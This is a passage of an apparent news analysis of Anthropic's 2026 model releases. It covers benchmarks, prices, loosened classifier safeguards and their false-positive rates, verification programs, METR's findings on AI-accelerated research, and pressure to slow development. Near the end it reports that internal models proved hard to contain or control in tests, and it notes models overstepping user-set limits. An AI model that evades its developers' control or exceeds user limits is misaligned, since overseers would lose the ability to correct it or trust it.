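| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work (Elo rating) | 1,669 | 1,800 | 1,785 |
| CVE Rediscovery | Finding known software flaws again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |

Fable 5.2 regained the lead on most tests seven weeks later, although Opus 5.5 kept a slightly higher Elo rating for knowledge work. Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Between the launches of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, a Mythos-class model was not always the best Claude model for a given job.

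The improvements were also larger than in May. Anthropic had called Opus 4.8 a modest improvement, but reported that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, at a lower cost per task. Sonnet 5 performed close to Opus 4.8 for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*. The company had said in May that it was developing a cheaper model with many of Opus's capabilities, and Sonnet 5 largely fulfilled that plan.

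In September, Anthropic again said new models would arrive "in the coming weeks", this time Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reported. Sonnet 5.5 arrived after 6 days and Haiku 5.5 after 15.

Frequent releases made more work for developers. Anthropic listed five ways code written for Sonnet 5 could fail on Sonnet 5.5, which replaced it after only 90 days. Developers could stay on an older model only temporarily. Anthropic shut down Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its release and scheduled the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November, 14 months after its launch.

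### Prices and subscriptions

Fable 5.1 had the same list price per token as Fable 5, but Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75%, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Cached input is text that the model has already processed and can reuse. An agent on a long task resends much of the same material at every step, so the cached price can matter more than the list price.

Anthropic cut Fable's main prices by a fifth with version 5.2, to $8 for input and $40 for output. Glasswing participants paid about three times as much for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so vetted users pay nothing extra for fewer restrictions. Fable usually cost twice as much per token as the current Opus, but the ratio rose to 2.5 for about seven weeks because Anthropic cut the price of Opus by a fifth in September and didn't cut Fable's until November.

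Subscribers had less certain access. After the trial period in July, they could use Fable 5 only with usage credits, according to Claude Marketplaces' *All issues*. Anthropic launched Opus 5 later that month and called it the strongest model on the Pro plan, which implies that Fable 5 was not a standard part of that plan. In November, Anthropic listed Fable 5.2 as available to Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise users, but the product page does not specify how much use each plan includes.

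TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* described Fable 5.2 as available to all users, but Anthropic's list leaves out the free plan. Free users apparently still had no access to a Mythos-class model more than five months after the promise. This breaks the promise to "all our customers" only if free users count as customers.

### Fewer false alarms and a new option for data retention

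Anthropic loosened the safeguards in several steps. After the August change to the biology classifier, Fable 5.1 cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% for some users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

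Webtekno's Turkish report, *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*, gives a further reduction of about 55% for Fable 5.2. If both reductions applied fully to security work, a user who hit 100 blocks on Fable 5 would hit about 18 on Fable 5.2. The figures include interventions that correctly stopped a harmful request, so they don't measure how many of the remaining blocks were mistakes.

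On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging developers for requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything, but only in categories where it had measured few false positives: biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Cybersecurity was not among them, which suggests that false positives were still more common there.

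Anthropic also kept its rule that prompts and answers be stored for 30 days, but it gave businesses a possible way around it. In September, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets its automated monitoring check for misuse in data that stays on the customer's own systems, so Anthropic does not have to store the conversations. The feature was still in private beta when Fable 5.2 came out. In the meantime, eligible customers with zero data retention agreements could use Fable 5.2 without giving up those agreements. This addressed the main reason some businesses avoided Fable 5 in June, although Anthropic still decided who was eligible.

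Anthropic made other rules stricter. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute doubted this, because Fable 5 had been on public sale for only a few weeks, too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops developers from altering the earlier part of a conversation and then sending the model's reasoning back to it. Anthropic said this makes large-scale copying harder. At first it enforced the check by default only for new accounts, but with Fable 5.2 it extended this to every account.

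### Verification and the remaining limits

In June, Anthropic could not give a clear timeline for letting outside security organisations apply for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was still restricted to Glasswing participants in September. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out, organisations could apply through two programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Cyber Verification Program, which dates from Opus 4.7, now covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as well as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biological research. This widens access considerably, because organisations no longer need Anthropic to choose them as partners first.

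Some businesses can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly without being vetted. Webtekno reported that any Claude Enterprise customer can access it through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool. Customers get the model's results for this one defensive task but cannot direct the model freely.

Customers without verification still cannot use Fable 5.2 for penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), writing exploits, or much of research biology. Anthropic's apps send flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A security professional using the newest Fable could therefore still get answers from a model released in May. Anthropic may have kept Opus 4.8 for security requests because it is less dangerous than Opus 5, which came close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but remained far behind at exploiting them.

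Opus customers also faced tighter limits in September. Anthropic had given Opus 5 fairly light safeguards that let it search source code for flaws but not scan compiled programs, which lack readable code. Anthropic expected these safeguards to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. But it judged Opus 5.5 comparable to Mythos 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity, so it gave the model the same safeguards as Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 sends most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8.

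In April, Anthropic could protect the public by withholding one unusually capable model. Five months later, its ordinary high-end model had comparable abilities, so the company had to restrict particular uses in both tiers. Customers lost very little outside those uses. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

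### METR's evidence on the speed of development

On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR information on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

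METR compared growth rates on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate depends partly on three unreleased models that METR identified, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times without them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz conceded that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the most important part of the case with the models they can use. One of the three may have become Fable 5.2, which came out four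 days after the report, but this cannot be confirmed from the codenames.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power for training. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this figure was very uncertain. If the figure is right and refers to the speed gained, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Researchers told METR that they mostly used Claude as an assistant and that it made few contributions entirely on its own.

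Staff estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees said they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, double the figure they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to run or colleagues to make decisions.

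METR also pointed out weaknesses in its main estimate. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI training tends to work best, so it may overstate general progress. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. On the other hand, future progress would be faster than the estimate if AI took over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

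Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both concerns are plausible, but the removals leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

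METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration at the time.

METR's findings make it more likely that AI helped Anthropic finish Opus 4.8 quickly, since that work fell within the year METR studied. They do not explain the 42-day interval well, because the next two Opus intervals were longer even though METR found that AI's contribution was growing. Anthropic seems to have used the extra speed mostly for larger improvements and more models, and how often it updated Opus remained a business decision.

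### The acceleration threshold in the securities filing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Mowshowitz noted that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

On 10 November, five days after the report, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, the document for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company observes or expects such an acceleration. Anthropic said it based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

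Cotra's view is closer to Anthropic's than it sounds. In the spring, Anthropic looked for a lasting doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI and found none. METR's central figures imply that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, but the uncertainty easily includes a doubling. Either way, Anthropic reversed its conclusion less than six months after the release of Opus 4.8.

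### Pressure to slow down

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The call followed several hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

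Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later and three more models by 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) said that this was the company's first release since the call, and that the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design had tested the model beforehand. It also reported that the model was much less likely than recent ones to overstep the limits users set.

The launches alone do not prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because Amodei had asked for slower growth in capabilities, not fewer products, and Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished when the essay appeared. But Fable 5.2 came only ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and was a large improvement on it, and METR found no sign by late October that progress had slowed. Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to continue. It was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, and OpenAI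 was competing for the same customers.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

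Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic similarly withheld Mythos Preview in April, but mainly because of what hackers might do with it. The danger with future models is that their own developer might not be able to control them, and classifiers that block hackers' requests offer little protection against that.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. METR's findings support the first point. If internal models are already speeding up research, a company that stopped selling its best models could still use them to build stronger successors, while customers and outside testers would know less about what those models could do.
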